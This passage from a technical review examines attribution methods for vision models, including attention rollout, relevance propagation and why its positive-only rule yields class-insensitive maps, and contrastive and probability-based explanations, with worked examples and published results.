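Several 2026 studies use rollout this way. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026), which trains vision transformers towards human patterns of attention, uses it because it follows the cumulative flow of information to [CLS], which the last layer's attention alone does not. *A Light Bilevel Refinement Aligns Self-Supervised Representations for Stronger Task-Specific Learning* (2026) uses it as a compact view of the whole model to compare training methods, on datasets chosen for their clearly defined foreground objects. The refined models often concentrated more on those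 objects, though this was judged from example images.

*GeoSEAN* (2026), which predicts the country where a photograph was taken, uses the most careful wording. It trains a small classifier on top of a frozen image encoder, and describes the encoder's rollout map as spatial emphasis rather than an explanation of the classifier's output. This description is right because the encoder is frozen, so its attention would be the same if the classifier were trained for a different task, such as recognising the weather.

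An attention map does not show what would happen if one changed the model, even when the map is read as an account of information flow. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) uses attention only as a first screen. It searches all 144 heads of a ViT for unusually concentrated attention on chest X-rays, picks one head, and then tests that head's causal role by replacing activations inside the model.

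Rollout is also worth keeping for its speed, since it needs no backward pass. In *There is More to Attention*, Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025) timed it at 0.011 seconds per image, compared with 0.182 seconds for the 2021 method of Chefer and colleagues. They also improved on rollout without using class information. Their method keeps the heads separate, multiplies each head's attention through the layers, and discards values that are not well above that head's average. A second version first weights the attention by class gradients.

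To compare the two versions, they removed patches from most to least important, then in the reverse order, and measured the gap between the results, where a larger gap is better. On ImageNet, adding the class raised the score only from 8.05 to 8.33. On photographs of single buildings it rose from 0.64 to 0.92, and on scenes with several objects from 0.075 to 0.30. These results roughly fit the argument about several active outputs, but in a simpler test that removed only the most important pixels, the two versions scored almost the same on scenes with several objects (0.323 without the class and 0.321 with it, where lower is better).

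Some tasks may not require a class-specific map. *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers* (2026) uses attention to choose which image patches matter for classification. In the paper's main configuration, a version of rollout restricted to selected layers beat gradient-weighted attention, using a single forward pass. A map that mixes the evidence for several classes is arguably an advantage when the aim is to keep whatever the classifier might need.

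Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, defend rollout on different grounds. They propose that an explanation is more faithful when it reads directly from the operations a model uses to route information, and they kept rollout rather than Chefer and colleagues' class-specific method because they considered rollout the most direct reading of a transformer's attention. They trained four kinds of model, three times each, on maps of defects on semiconductor wafers, in nine classes. They explained a small ViT with rollout and the other three with Grad-CAM, then set the highest-scoring pixels to zero step by step and averaged the probability of the predicted class over the steps. A lower average means that the removed pixels mattered more to the prediction. The average was 0.211 for the ViT with rollout and between 0.432 and 0.525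 for the others.

Their own checks weaken the result considerably. RISE, a slower method that masks the input at random thousands of times, scored between 0.09 and 0.13 on all four models. When they blurred pixels instead of setting them to zero, the ViT with rollout fell from first place to third, at 0.693 against 0.559 for the best model. On photographs of manufactured objects, it had the worst deletion score of the four, but its maps overlapped best with the actual defects. The main comparison also changes both the model and the explanation method at once. Every test followed only the predicted class, so none of them checked whether the map would suit another class.

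Kibria and Lafond (2026) give the most direct defence of rollout in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*. They keep it because each image in their main dataset, 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, contains a single labelled object. They trained one ViT to classify the birds and another to caption them, fine-tuned both as classifiers, and compared the two using rollout and a gradient-weighted version of it. The table gives the average probability of the correct class as they masked patches, starting with the highest-scoring, so lower is better.

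| Model and images | First training task | Rollout | Gradient-weighted rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, birds | Classification | 0.120 | 0.176 |
| ViT-B/16, birds | Captions | 0.090 | 0.133 |
| ViT-B/16, pets | Classification | 0.325 | 0.375 |
| ViT-B/16, pets | Captions | 0.279 | 0.312 |
| ViT-L/16, birds | Classification | 0.181 | 0.143 |
| ViT-L/16, birds | Captions | 0.157 | 0.127 |

Rollout did better on the smaller model and worse on the larger one, so leaving out the class did not consistently hurt the results. The caption-trained model scored lower in every comparison with both methods, so the choice between them did not change the answer to the study's main question. However, the gradient-weighted version is a weak comparison for rollout. It gives each head a single weight, its average gradient, so it cannot favour one patch over another within a head, whereas Chefer and colleagues'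 method can.

An image with one labelled object can also have more than one active output. The bird classifiers were right about 85% of the time, and each mistake involved at least two relevant classes, the correct species and the predicted one. Kibria and Lafond found that the caption-trained model's maps were more concentrated and put less weight on the background whether its prediction was right or wrong. A map concentrated on the bird therefore does not show that the model has identified the right species, and rollout cannot show which markings led it to the wrong one.

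## Why relevance propagation can ignore the class it starts from

Rollout gives every class the same map because its formula doesn't include the class. LRP starts from a chosen class, yet Gu and colleagues got almost the same map whichever class they chose. The main cause seems to be a common version of LRP that passes relevance only along positive contributions. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) showed that repeating this step over many layers removes the differences between classes.

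### The positive-only rule

The basic LRP rule divides relevance in proportion to the contributions x_j w_ji, so a share can be negative. The z⁺ rule first replaces negative contributions with zero:

R_j = Σ_i ( (x_j w_ji)⁺ / Σ_k (x_k w_ki)⁺ ) · R_i,

where (a)⁺ is a when a is positive and zero otherwise. In the earlier linear example, x_1 contributed 4 to the cat logit and x_2 contributed −2. The z⁺ rule gives x_1 all of the cat's relevance and x_2 none. For the dog logit, the contributions were 2 and 1, so the shares are two thirds and one third.

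The alpha-beta rule in LRP weights positive shares by α and negative ones by β, with α − β = 1 to conserve total relevance. Samek and colleagues point out that setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z⁺ rule, which Excitation Backprop also uses.

The z⁺ rule keeps every share between 0 and 1, so relevance can't explode when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) also gives the rule a theoretical basis by approximating each neuron's relevance with a first-order Taylor expansion around a "root point", an input at which that relevance is zero. Different root points give different rules, and the z⁺ rule comes from one that stays non-negative, which suits inputs that have passed through a ReLU. But Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, argue that the theory hardly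 restricts the choice of root point. They show that if the root point may vary with a layer's input, the theory can justify any map, so it gives little reason to prefer this rule.

### How the classes merge

The shares in layer l form a matrix Z_l, with one row per input and one column per output. Each column shows how one output divides its relevance. The relevance on the input is then

R = Z_1 Z_2 … Z_n e_t,

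where e_t is 1 for the target class and 0 for every other class. The matrices depend on the image and the model's weights but not on t. The target class only selects a column of the last matrix, Z_n, and the other matrices then treat that column in the same way for every class.

This is also true of the basic rule. Under the z⁺ rule, however, no matrix entry is negative, and each column sums to one if we ignore biases. Each step of the backward pass therefore takes a weighted average of the columns of the matrices closer to the input, and repeated averaging makes the relevance for different classes more similar.

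For example, suppose every layer has the matrix M = [[0.7, 0.4], [0.3, 0.6]] and propagation starts with a relevance of 1 on one of two classes.

| Layers passed | Starting from class 1 | Starting from class 2 | Difference in each entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.3 |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.09 |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | 0.027 |
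| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) | 0.002 |

Each layer multiplies the difference by 0.3. After five layers, both classes give nearly the same map, and further layers would bring both closer to (4/7, 3/7).

Propagation can conserve relevance and still depend on the class it starts from. The matrix [[1.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 1.5]] also has columns that add up to one, but it doubles the difference between the two classes' relevance at every layer. After five layers, the two classes give (16.5, −15.5) and (−15.5, 16.5). Negative shares can therefore keep the classes distinct, but the values become very large.

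Sixt and colleagues state a theorem about sequences of non-negative matrices A_1, A_2, A_3, … that are bounded in size and approach a limit. If the limit has no zero column and no two orthogonal columns, the product of the sequence tends to a rank-1 matrix cγᵀ, where c and γ are vectors. Multiplying this matrix by any vector v gives c times the number γᵀv. In relevance propagation, v encodes the class and c is the map, so changing the class only rescales the map and leaves the heatmap the same.

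The condition on orthogonal columns concerns how much a layer's outputs share their inputs. Two non-negative columns are orthogonal only if no row has a nonzero entry in both, meaning the two outputs send relevance to separate inputs. Fully connected layers satisfy the theorem's conditions, but a 1-by-1 convolution does not because it processes each image location separately. Relevance then converges within each location, but the class can still affect how much relevance each location receives. The windows of larger convolutions overlap, so convergence spreads across the image, though more slowly than in fully connected layers.

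In geometric terms, the proof starts with the columns of the first matrix, which are vectors with no negative coordinates and together span a cone. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix gives new columns that are mixtures of the old ones with non-negative weights, so they lie inside the cone. Each multiplication narrows the cone until it is close to a single direction. In the example above, the angle between the two classes shrinks from 90 degrees to 33 after one layer, 10 after two and about a quarter of a degree after five.

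The theorem covers a product of infinitely many matrices, so Sixt and colleagues also tested whether 16 layers are enough by simulating chains of random matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network. Non-negative matrices converged exponentially fast, and after seven multiplications the columns of the product were the same up to rounding error. The last layer, where the classes separate, has the weakest influence on the attribution map because it is furthest from the input.

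### The experiments

Sixt and colleagues tested VGG-16 and ResNet-50, a deeper network with skip connections, on 200 ImageNet images. They also tested a small six-layer network.

The random-logit test compares a map for the correct class with a map for a randomly chosen logit. The comparison uses SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images. The z⁺ rule and the other methods that converged scored very close to 1, while the remaining methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

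In a second test, called cosine similarity convergence, Sixt and colleagues tracked the loss of information layer by layer. They replaced the relevance at a late layer with two random vectors, passed both backwards, and measured the cosine similarity between the results at each earlier layer. A cosine of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, so the starting vector affects only the scale. They used five random vectors per image, for a total of 1,000 backward paths. The cosine reached at least 0.99 for all the modified backward rules except DeepLIFT and the basic LRP rule, which they count as a gradient method. The median for the z⁺ rule was above 0.999999 even in the six-layer network, so the effect does not require a very deep network.

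In one example, they also used the z⁺ rule on VGG-16 to explain "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" for the same image. After rescaling both relevance maps to run from 0 to 1, they reported a difference of only 0.000371 in the L1 norm, which is based on absolute differences.

Finally, Sixt and colleagues replaced the network's weights with random numbers, starting from the last layer. The maps from the converging methods stayed almost the same even after some of the convolutional layers were randomised. Randomising the last layer sometimes flipped the sign of a z⁺ map, which is consistent with the theorem because the number multiplying c can change sign. They allowed for this by also comparing the original map with the inverted map and keeping the higher similarity.

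The alpha-beta rule allows some negative relevance, but it still converged with its most common setting, α = 2 and β = 1. With α = 5 and β = 4, it converged less on VGG-16 but produced noisier maps, and it still converged considerably on ResNet-50.

DeepLIFT was the only modified method to pass. It compares each activation with its value on a reference input, such as a blurred copy of the image, and passes the differences backwards. It also keeps positive and negative relevance separate but lets each affect the other. For example, negative relevance becomes positive when it passes through a negative weight. To test whether this mixing explained DeepLIFT's success, Sixt and colleagues removed it. That left two separate chains of matrices, and the altered method converged, as the theory predicted. This test is probably their best evidence for the mechanism, because it changes only the feature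 that should matter under the theory.

Sixt and colleagues suggest several reasons why the problem had attracted little attention. Nobody knows what the correct map is, so users can blame the network for a strange one. The standard image datasets also label only one object class per picture. In some applications, the later layers may matter little. Their example is brain scans in Alzheimer's disease, where local features are enough to predict the disease and there is little conflicting evidence.

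### Masks and pooling switches

Gu and colleagues had proposed a different explanation two years earlier. Neurons whose ReLU outputs zero receive no relevance. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small region, sends relevance back only to the neuron that had that value. The forward pass fixes these ReLU masks and pooling switches before anyone chooses a class. Gu and colleagues argue that the same neurons therefore receive relevance for every class, and that the heatmap shows this common pattern.

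They also ruled out approximation error as a cause. The propagation rules come from a first-order Taylor approximation, whose error might have blurred the differences between classes. But they proved that, under the theory's own assumptions, including all the higher-order terms leads to the same rules.

The masks limit where relevance can go, but they do not determine how much each place receives. In the example with M, every entry is positive, so there are no masks, and the maps for the two classes still merge. The matrix with negative entries also sends relevance to both inputs for both classes, but it gives the two classes opposite maps. Identical masks are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for identical maps.

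Gradients can be used to test Gu and colleagues' explanation on real networks, because they pass through the same masks and switches. If these were the whole explanation, gradient maps should be as insensitive to the class as z⁺ maps. Gu and colleagues accept this and extend their explanation to plain gradients. In the random-logit test, however, gradient maps changed with the class far more than z⁺ maps did, which counts against the explanation. Sixt and colleagues also reject it, in one sentence, but they describe it as blaming "missing" masks and switches, whereas Gu and colleagues blamed their presence.

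### Do plain gradients depend on the class?

Sixt and colleagues find that the gradient doesn't converge, and they exempt all methods that rely directly on it from their criticism. This also seems to contradict Chefer and colleagues, who list gradient times input and three related methods as class-agnostic in practice.

Part of the disagreement is about how similar two maps must be to count as the same. Someone could reasonably call two maps with an SSIM between 0.4 and 0.8 similar. Sixt and colleagues also made their gradient maps by summing absolute values over the colour channels, which hides any difference in sign and can make the maps for two classes look more alike than they are.

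Noise has the opposite effect. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examined the SSIM formula, which includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of maps A and B, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a constant. Two unrelated noise maps have a covariance of about zero, so this factor is small when their variances are large compared with C. In a test that rewards low similarity, random noise will therefore score very well. Binder and colleagues add that the gradients of ReLU networks statistically resemble noise.

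They were criticising tests that randomise the model's weights, but the formula is the same when the two maps are for different classes. A similarity close to 1 is good evidence that a map ignores the class, since noise would not make two maps agree. A low similarity is weaker evidence that the map depends on the class. Most likely, plain gradients do depend on the class, contrary to a strict reading of Chefer and colleagues, but the random-logit test can't show whether the changes follow the evidence for each class.

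### Replies from the developers of LRP

Researchers working on LRP had noticed the problem before 2020. Sixt and Landgraf point out that Montavon and colleagues had advised in 2018 that using fewer fully connected layers helps relevance stay connected to the predicted concept. Kohlbrenner and colleagues recommended using the basic rule in the fully connected layers and an alpha-beta rule in the convolutional ones, and reported that the maps then changed with the class. Sarpong and Commey still describe mixing rules across layers as more faithful in practice than any single rule.

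Sixt and colleagues found that the combination solved only part of the problem. On VGG-16, the fully connected layers preserved information about the class, but convergence began at the first layer that used the alpha-beta rule. If the last convolutional layer has an 8-by-8 grid, for instance, the class can brighten or dim each of the 64 regions but has little effect on the details within a region. That could separate a cat on the left from a dog on the right, but not show which details of one animal support which breed. On ResNet-50, even this coarse separation largely failed, because the last convolutions work on a 7-by-7 grid, where a few overlapping filters cover the whole image. Contrastive LRP, which subtracts a second map, does not remove the convergence either.

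Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, questioned whether the convergence matters in practice. They tested a model that combined a convolutional network with a language component, using computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple objects and questions such as what colour a particular object is. They assumed that a good map should put most of its relevance on the object in question. For correctly answered questions about a single object, LRP placed 85% of its relevance there on average, compared with 49% for the gradient and 43% for gradient times input. The best version of LRP used the z⁺ rule in every hidden layer. They could not confirm any harm from convergence in their 12-layer network, and suggested that it might become important only in much deeper ones.

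However, their test varied only the question, not the answer that the map was meant to explain. Sixt and Landgraf trained the same kind of model, to an accuracy of 93.47%, and varied both for 1,000 maps. When they explained a wrong answer from the same category instead of the correct one, the maps did not visibly change. When they asked a different question, the maps highlighted other regions. The model uses the question in its calculations for every pair of image locations, so a new question changes the activations and therefore the matrices Z_l, but a new target answer leaves those matrices unchanged.

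The z⁺ rule can therefore find the right object while ignoring the target class. This may also explain why mixed rules, which others recommend for separating classes, did no better in the tests by Arras and colleagues. But the experiment with wrong answers is not decisive by itself, because maps that highlight the same place for different answers may be correct. If the question is about the colour of a sphere, the evidence for both "red" and "blue" is on the sphere.

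Arras and colleagues make a similar argument about ordinary image classifiers. The network detects every important feature in the image, whatever the class, and only the last layer combines the features into separate scores. They are therefore not surprised that maps for different classes look alike, and they consider class-discriminativeness a slightly overstated goal for networks trained on single-label images. However, the same feature can still contribute differently to each class. In the example with a dog, a cat and grass, both classes used the same attention weights, but the dog patch raised one logit and lowered the other.

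Binder and colleagues reply to the experiments with random weights. In a network with skip connections, much of the signal bypasses a randomised layer. When they randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the new logits were still clearly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should also have stayed partly the same. They recommend using such tests only to check whether randomisation has any effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

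This weakens the evidence from randomised weights but not from the random-logit test, which keeps the model unchanged and explains a different output. Another of their arguments applies to both tests. If the early layers don't respond to some part of an image, such as a smooth lake, no class score can depend on it, and every class's map should be blank there. Maps for different classes should therefore be somewhat similar, although this would hardly explain an SSIM close to 1.

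Binder and colleagues also blurred the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 ImageNet images and tracked the model's output. They report that several versions of LRP clearly beat gradient methods on this test. A method can do well on it by finding the regions that matter to one class, even if it would give the same map for every other class, so this result is compatible with the findings of Sixt and colleagues.

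### What carries over to transformers

Sixt and colleagues did not test transformers, but they noted that unrolling a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step, turns it into a feed-forward network, so positive-only rules should converge there too. The same reasoning applies to any part of a transformer where the relevance shares are never negative.

Relevance propagation can still ignore the starting class when activations are signed, as GELU's are. Chefer and colleagues adapt the positive-only rule by keeping the terms in which the product x_j w_ji is at least zero, so a negative activation with a negative weight counts as a positive contribution. The resulting shares are still non-negative and still add up to one, so a chain of linear layers under this rule would behave much like the one in the theorem.

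Skip connections slow the convergence. If each layer sends half of its relevance through the skip connection and half through M from the earlier example, the difference between the classes is multiplied by 0.65 at each step instead of 0.3. After five steps it is 0.12, compared with 0.002 without the skip connection. But a 12-layer ViT has two skip connections per layer, and after 24 such steps the difference would be about 0.00003. Skip connections did not prevent convergence in ResNet-50 either.

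In transformers, unlike in ResNet-50, both branches of a skip connection can carry negative values. The branches can then nearly cancel, and the basic rule gives them very large shares of opposite sign. Chefer and colleagues describe this instability and add a normalisation step to control it. The theorem does not cover chains with such negative shares. The negative shares might preserve the difference between classes, as in the second matrix above, or mainly add noise. In the simulations by Sixt and colleagues, chains with a sufficiently small negative part still converged.

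Attention could make convergence worse. Convolutions mix only nearby locations, so the class can still change the relative brightness of different regions, whereas softmax gives every token a positive attention weight, so a single attention layer can mix relevance from the whole image. For a classifier that uses only [CLS], relevance also starts on the same token for every class, and the classes differ only in how that relevance is distributed among the entries of the final [CLS] vector. If positive-only rules average away those differences before attention passes the relevance to the patches, the heatmaps will be nearly the same for every class.

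## Evidence for one class rather than another

Every attribution method explains a number, usually the logit of one class. If that number is instead the difference between two logits, y_t − y_u, the map shows what put class t ahead of class u. The rest of the method can stay the same. The gradient of the difference is the difference of the gradients, and LRP can start with y_t on class t and −y_u on class u. For both gradients and LRP, the result is the same as making one map per class and subtracting the map for u from the map for t.

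In the example with a dog, a cat and grass, the correct maps were (2.8, −1.2, 0.6) for "dog" and (−1.4, 2.2, 0.6) for "cat". Subtracting the second from the first gives the map for "dog rather than cat", (4.2, −3.4, 0). Its scores add up to 0.8, the difference between the dog logit of 2.2 and the cat logit of 1.4. The grass raised both logits by 0.6, so its score in the difference is 0.

The subtraction has to come before any step that discards signs. Taking absolute values first would give the dog patch a score of 2.8 − 1.4 = 1.4 instead of 4.2, because its effect against the cat would count as evidence for the cat.

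### Contrastive LRP

Gu and colleagues used contrast to repair the LRP maps that they had found to be almost identical for every class. They observed that the edges of objects receive high relevance whichever class one explains, while the pixels specific to a class receive more relevance for that class than for others. Their method, contrastive LRP, makes a second map for an opposing class and keeps only the positive part of the difference:

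R_CLRP = max(0, R − R_dual).

If the target is "zebra", the opposing class is "non-zebra", which CLRP1 and CLRP2 construct differently. CLRP1 spreads the zebra logit evenly over all the other classes and propagates it from there. CLRP2 starts from "zebra" but reverses the sign of that class's weights in the last layer. Under the z⁺ rule, which follows only positive contributions, the relevance then goes to the features that lowered the zebra logit. In the earlier linear example, x_1 contributed 4 to a cat logit of 2 and x_2 contributed −2. The z⁺ rule gives (2, 0) with the original weights and (0, 2) with the reversed ones, so CLRP2 returns (2, 0).

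Because LRP conserves relevance, R and R_dual have the same total, and Gu and colleagues can subtract them without rescaling. They point out that rescaling would depend on the largest value in each map, which might come from a single noisy pixel. But with equal totals, contrastive LRP compares shares of relevance rather than amounts. In the dog and cat example, CLRP1 with the basic rule would start the cat map from 2.2 instead of 1.4, which raises its grass score from 0.6 to 0.94. The grass then scores −0.34 for "dog" before clipping, although it supported both classes equally.

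In photographs of zebras and elephants together, ordinary LRP highlighted both animals whichever class was being explained, while both contrastive versions highlighted only the target animal. Gu and colleagues add that the maps always differed between classes, though similar classes got similar maps, and that the maps did not always make sense for each class.

They also ran two tests on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The first was a pointing game, which normally counts a hit if the highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box drawn around the target object. Always pointing at the centre of the image does surprisingly well on ImageNet, so they made the game harder. They kept the highest-scoring pixels that together held a given fraction of the map's total score, and counted a hit only if all of them fell inside the box. Both contrastive versions consistently beat LRP.

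In the second test, they replaced a 9-by-9 patch around the highest-scoring pixel with average pixel values and measured how far the output for the correct class fell. A larger drop is better.

| Network | Random patch | Gradient | Guided Backpropagation | LRP | CLRP1 | CLRP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.077 | 0.172 | 0.184 | 0.162 | 0.209 | 0.203 |
| VGG-16 | 0.081 | 0.376 | 0.448 | 0.371 | 0.384 | 0.391 |

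The gain over LRP is clear on AlexNet but small on VGG-16, where Guided Backpropagation did best. Guided Backpropagation passes gradients backwards but drops the negative ones at each ReLU, and Gu and colleagues list it among the methods whose maps hardly depend on the class. It could still do best because the test follows only the correct class, which is usually the most prominent object in an ImageNet picture.

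Sixt and colleagues object that subtraction does not fix the cause of the problem, because the positive-only layers have already made the two maps converge. Subtracting removes the large part the maps share, and rescaling the heatmap makes the remainder visible, but neither step restores detail that the propagation has averaged away. Sixt and colleagues make the same objection to a contrastive version of Excitation Backprop, which allows negative shares only in the last layer. They expect its maps to become insensitive to the class again in a network with more fully connected layers.

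The remainder contains some information about the class, since contrastive LRP separated the zebras from the elephants. It is less clear whether the remainder's finer details can be trusted.

### Weighting the rivals by their probability

Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, criticise CLRP1 for penalising all non-target classes equally. With 1,000 classes, each of the other 999 receives about 0.1% of the negative relevance, whether or not it appears in the picture. Their method starts with p_t(1 − p_t) on the target class and −p_t·p_n on every other class n. These values also sum to zero, but the other classes with the highest predicted probabilities get the largest penalties.

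Suppose a model gives "zebra" a probability of 50%, "elephant" 40%, and all other classes together 10%. The zebra class starts with a relevance of 0.25, the elephant class with −0.20, and the other classes with a total of −0.05, so the elephant class receives 80% of the negative relevance.

Iwana and colleagues repeated the patch test on VGG-16, first for the correct class and then for the class with the second-highest probability. The second test checks class-specificity better, since a method that always finds the main object should fail it. Softmax-gradient LRP lowered the second class's probability the most at every patch size, followed by contrastive LRP. With ordinary LRP, covering the highest-scoring point raised the second class's probability, presumably because the point lay on the main object. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with Guided Backpropagation, did slightly better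 than the other methods for the correct class with larger patches but relatively poorly for the second class.

Softmax-gradient LRP did badly when the target filled the whole image or was a minor part of it, such as chocolate sauce on a plate of food. It uses the z⁺ rule in the hidden layers, so the objection about convergence should apply to it too.

### Why a probability is already contrastive

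The starting values in softmax-gradient LRP are the derivatives of the target's probability with respect to each logit. One can get a similar contrast with an ordinary gradient method by explaining p_t instead of y_t. The logarithm of the softmax formula is

log p_t = y_t − log Σ_k exp(y_k).

The gradient of the last term is Σ_k p_k ∇y_k, the average of all the classes' gradients weighted by their probabilities. Since ∇p_t = p_t ∇log p_t,

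∇p_t = p_t (∇y_t − Σ_k p_k ∇y_k).

The sum includes class t itself. Moving that term out gives

∇p_t = p_t (1 − p_t) (∇y_t − Σ_{s≠t} α_s ∇y_s), with α_s = p_s / (1 − p_t).

The weights α_s add up to one over the rivals, so the gradient of the probability is p_t(1 − p_t) times the difference between the gradient of the target's logit and a weighted average of its rivals' logit gradients. With two classes, that average is just the other class's gradient. In the dog and cat example, p_t(1 − p_t) is 0.214, so gradient times input for the probability of "dog" gives (0.90, −0.73, 0), which makes the same heatmap as (4.2, −3.4, 0). The gradient of the logit y_t contains no term for any other class.

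Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive the same result and generally recommend explaining probabilities. The main drawback is that the factor p_t(1 − p_t) approaches zero when the model is nearly certain, so the whole gradient can vanish. They therefore make an exception for methods this affects, such as Grad-CAM, which may work better with logits.

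They also suggest explaining log p_t, but found that it rarely made a noticeable difference. This is expected for a method that uses one gradient per image, because the gradients of p_t and log p_t differ only by the factor p_t, which rescaling the heatmap removes. In their example image, the choice mattered only for a method that combines gradients from several versions of the input, each with its own p_t. Taking the logarithm still leaves a factor of 1 − p_t, which approaches zero as the model becomes certain of class t. Explaining the log-odds, log(p_t / (1 − p_t)), removes both factors and leaves exactly the contrast in brackets.

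### Changing the logits without changing a prediction

The stronger argument against logits builds on the earlier point that softmax cancels anything added equally to every logit. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) add the same arbitrary function of the input, g(x), to every logit. The probabilities and the training loss stay the same, but the gradient of each logit changes by ∇g. They conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own".

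In the dog and cat example, suppose the grass patch adds another 3 to both logits.

| | Dog patch | Cat patch | Grass | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, before | 2.8 | −1.2 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 69% |
| Dog, after | 2.8 | −1.2 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 69% |
| Cat, before | −1.4 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 31% |
| Cat, after | −1.4 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 31% |

Grass is now the top-scoring patch for both classes, although the model makes the same predictions as before. The map for "dog rather than cat" is still (4.2, −3.4, 0).

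*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on a VGG-19 trained on ImageNet. After the alteration, heatmaps made from the logits tended to highlight the upper left corner whatever the image's class, while heatmaps made from the probabilities did not change. A term that has no effect on a model's predictions can therefore make a class-specific method produce nearly class-insensitive maps.

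Ordinary training does not add such a term, and logit gradients usually look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that they look sensible because the logits also act as an implicit model of what images of each class look like. To test this, they trained an 18-layer ResNet to bring the implicit model closer to the real distribution of images. The gradient maps became more structured, though accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. When they made the match worse, the maps deteriorated. If they are right, a logit map may partly show how typical each region is of the class, rather than what decided the classification.

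This argument applies only to softmax. If each class has its own sigmoid output, adding g(x) changes the probabilities, so training fixes the value of each logit. Even with softmax, a logit map can correctly describe how a particular network computed y_t. But two networks with identical predictions can have different logit maps, so the map describes the network's internal arithmetic as well as its decision.

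### Contrast with all the other classes

Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, compare three ways to choose the rival. Mean contrast subtracts the unweighted average of all the other classes' maps, max contrast subtracts the map of the strongest rival, and weighted contrast uses the weights α_s above. They prove that for a range of gradient methods, including Grad-CAM without its final ReLU, weighted contrast is equivalent to explaining the probability, so it needs only one backward pass however many classes there are.

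On a dataset of 200 bird species, mean contrast hardly changed the original Grad-CAM map, because the other 199 maps largely cancelled one another. Max contrast gave exactly opposite maps for the two most likely species, because each was the other's most likely alternative, and it left out the third most likely species. Only weighted contrast showed that, in one photograph, the bird's head supported both the most likely species and the third, but supported the third more.

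Their main test used images where the second most likely class had a probability above 10%. They blurred either the regions that a map scored as negative or those it scored as positive, and measured the probability of each of the top two classes relative to the other. If the map for a class is right, that class's relative probability should rise when only its positive regions remain sharp and fall when only its negative regions do.

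In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated the test on the bird images with their own code. The table gives the results for Grad-CAM.

| Class and study | Before blurring | Positive regions kept: logit | Positive regions kept: weighted | Negative regions kept: logit | Negative regions kept: weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, Wang and Wang | 0.710 | 0.752 | 0.845 | 0.440 | 0.248 |
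| First, Eriksson and colleagues | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 | 0.428 | 0.271 |
| Second, Wang and Wang | 0.290 | 0.406 | 0.776 | 0.418 | 0.137 |
| Second, Eriksson and colleagues | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

The contrast matters most for the second class. Keeping only the regions that its logit map marked as negative should have lowered the class's relative probability, but raised it. Keeping only those that the weighted map marked as negative did lower it. The two studies agree closely.

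However, both measure success by comparing two classes, which is the comparison weighted contrast is designed to explain. Eriksson and colleagues call the results "very expected" for this reason. The same caveat applies to another of Wang and Wang's tests, which shifted every pixel slightly in the direction given by a map. Contrastive maps raised the probability and accuracy more, while logit maps raised the logit more. Wang and Wang say that logit maps locate objects better, and that the choice should depend on what the user wants to know.

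In their reproduction, Eriksson and colleagues also found that the published equation for the pixel-shifting test was wrong. Wang and Wang confirmed in correspondence that they had used a limit three times larger than the one they reported. The reproduced heatmaps had much larger negative areas than the originals, probably because they were plotted differently, but the original paper does not describe its plotting well enough to check this.

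They then tried the idea on other methods. It worked with XGradCAM, a close relative of Grad-CAM. With FullGrad, another gradient method, every score was negative, and the maps were usable only after normalisation.

Weighted contrast also made little difference when one class dominated. On images where the second class had a probability below 10%, keeping the positive regions left the top class at 0.981 with the logit map and 0.979 with the weighted one. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that the many weak classes cancel one another out, much as they do in mean contrast. They also found that a class's map tends to get stronger as its logit rises, so the dominant class's map outweighs what remains.

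They also fine-tuned a vision transformer (ViT) on photographs of 101 kinds of food. Grad-CAM mostly produced nonsense, with or without contrast, which they attribute to the way attention mixes patches. Gradient-weighted rollout worked better. On a plate of rice and noodles, it highlighted the appropriate food for each class, and taking the gradient from the probability made the maps more detailed. On another image, with one dominant class and many weak rivals, contrast made little difference. They judged the transformer maps only by eye, so the blurring results above apply only to convolutional networks.

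### Choosing between next words

A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. An explanation of one word's logit alone mixes evidence about grammar, tense and meaning, so it may reveal little about why the model preferred that word to a close alternative. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) therefore explain the difference between the model's outputs for the predicted word and a chosen alternative.

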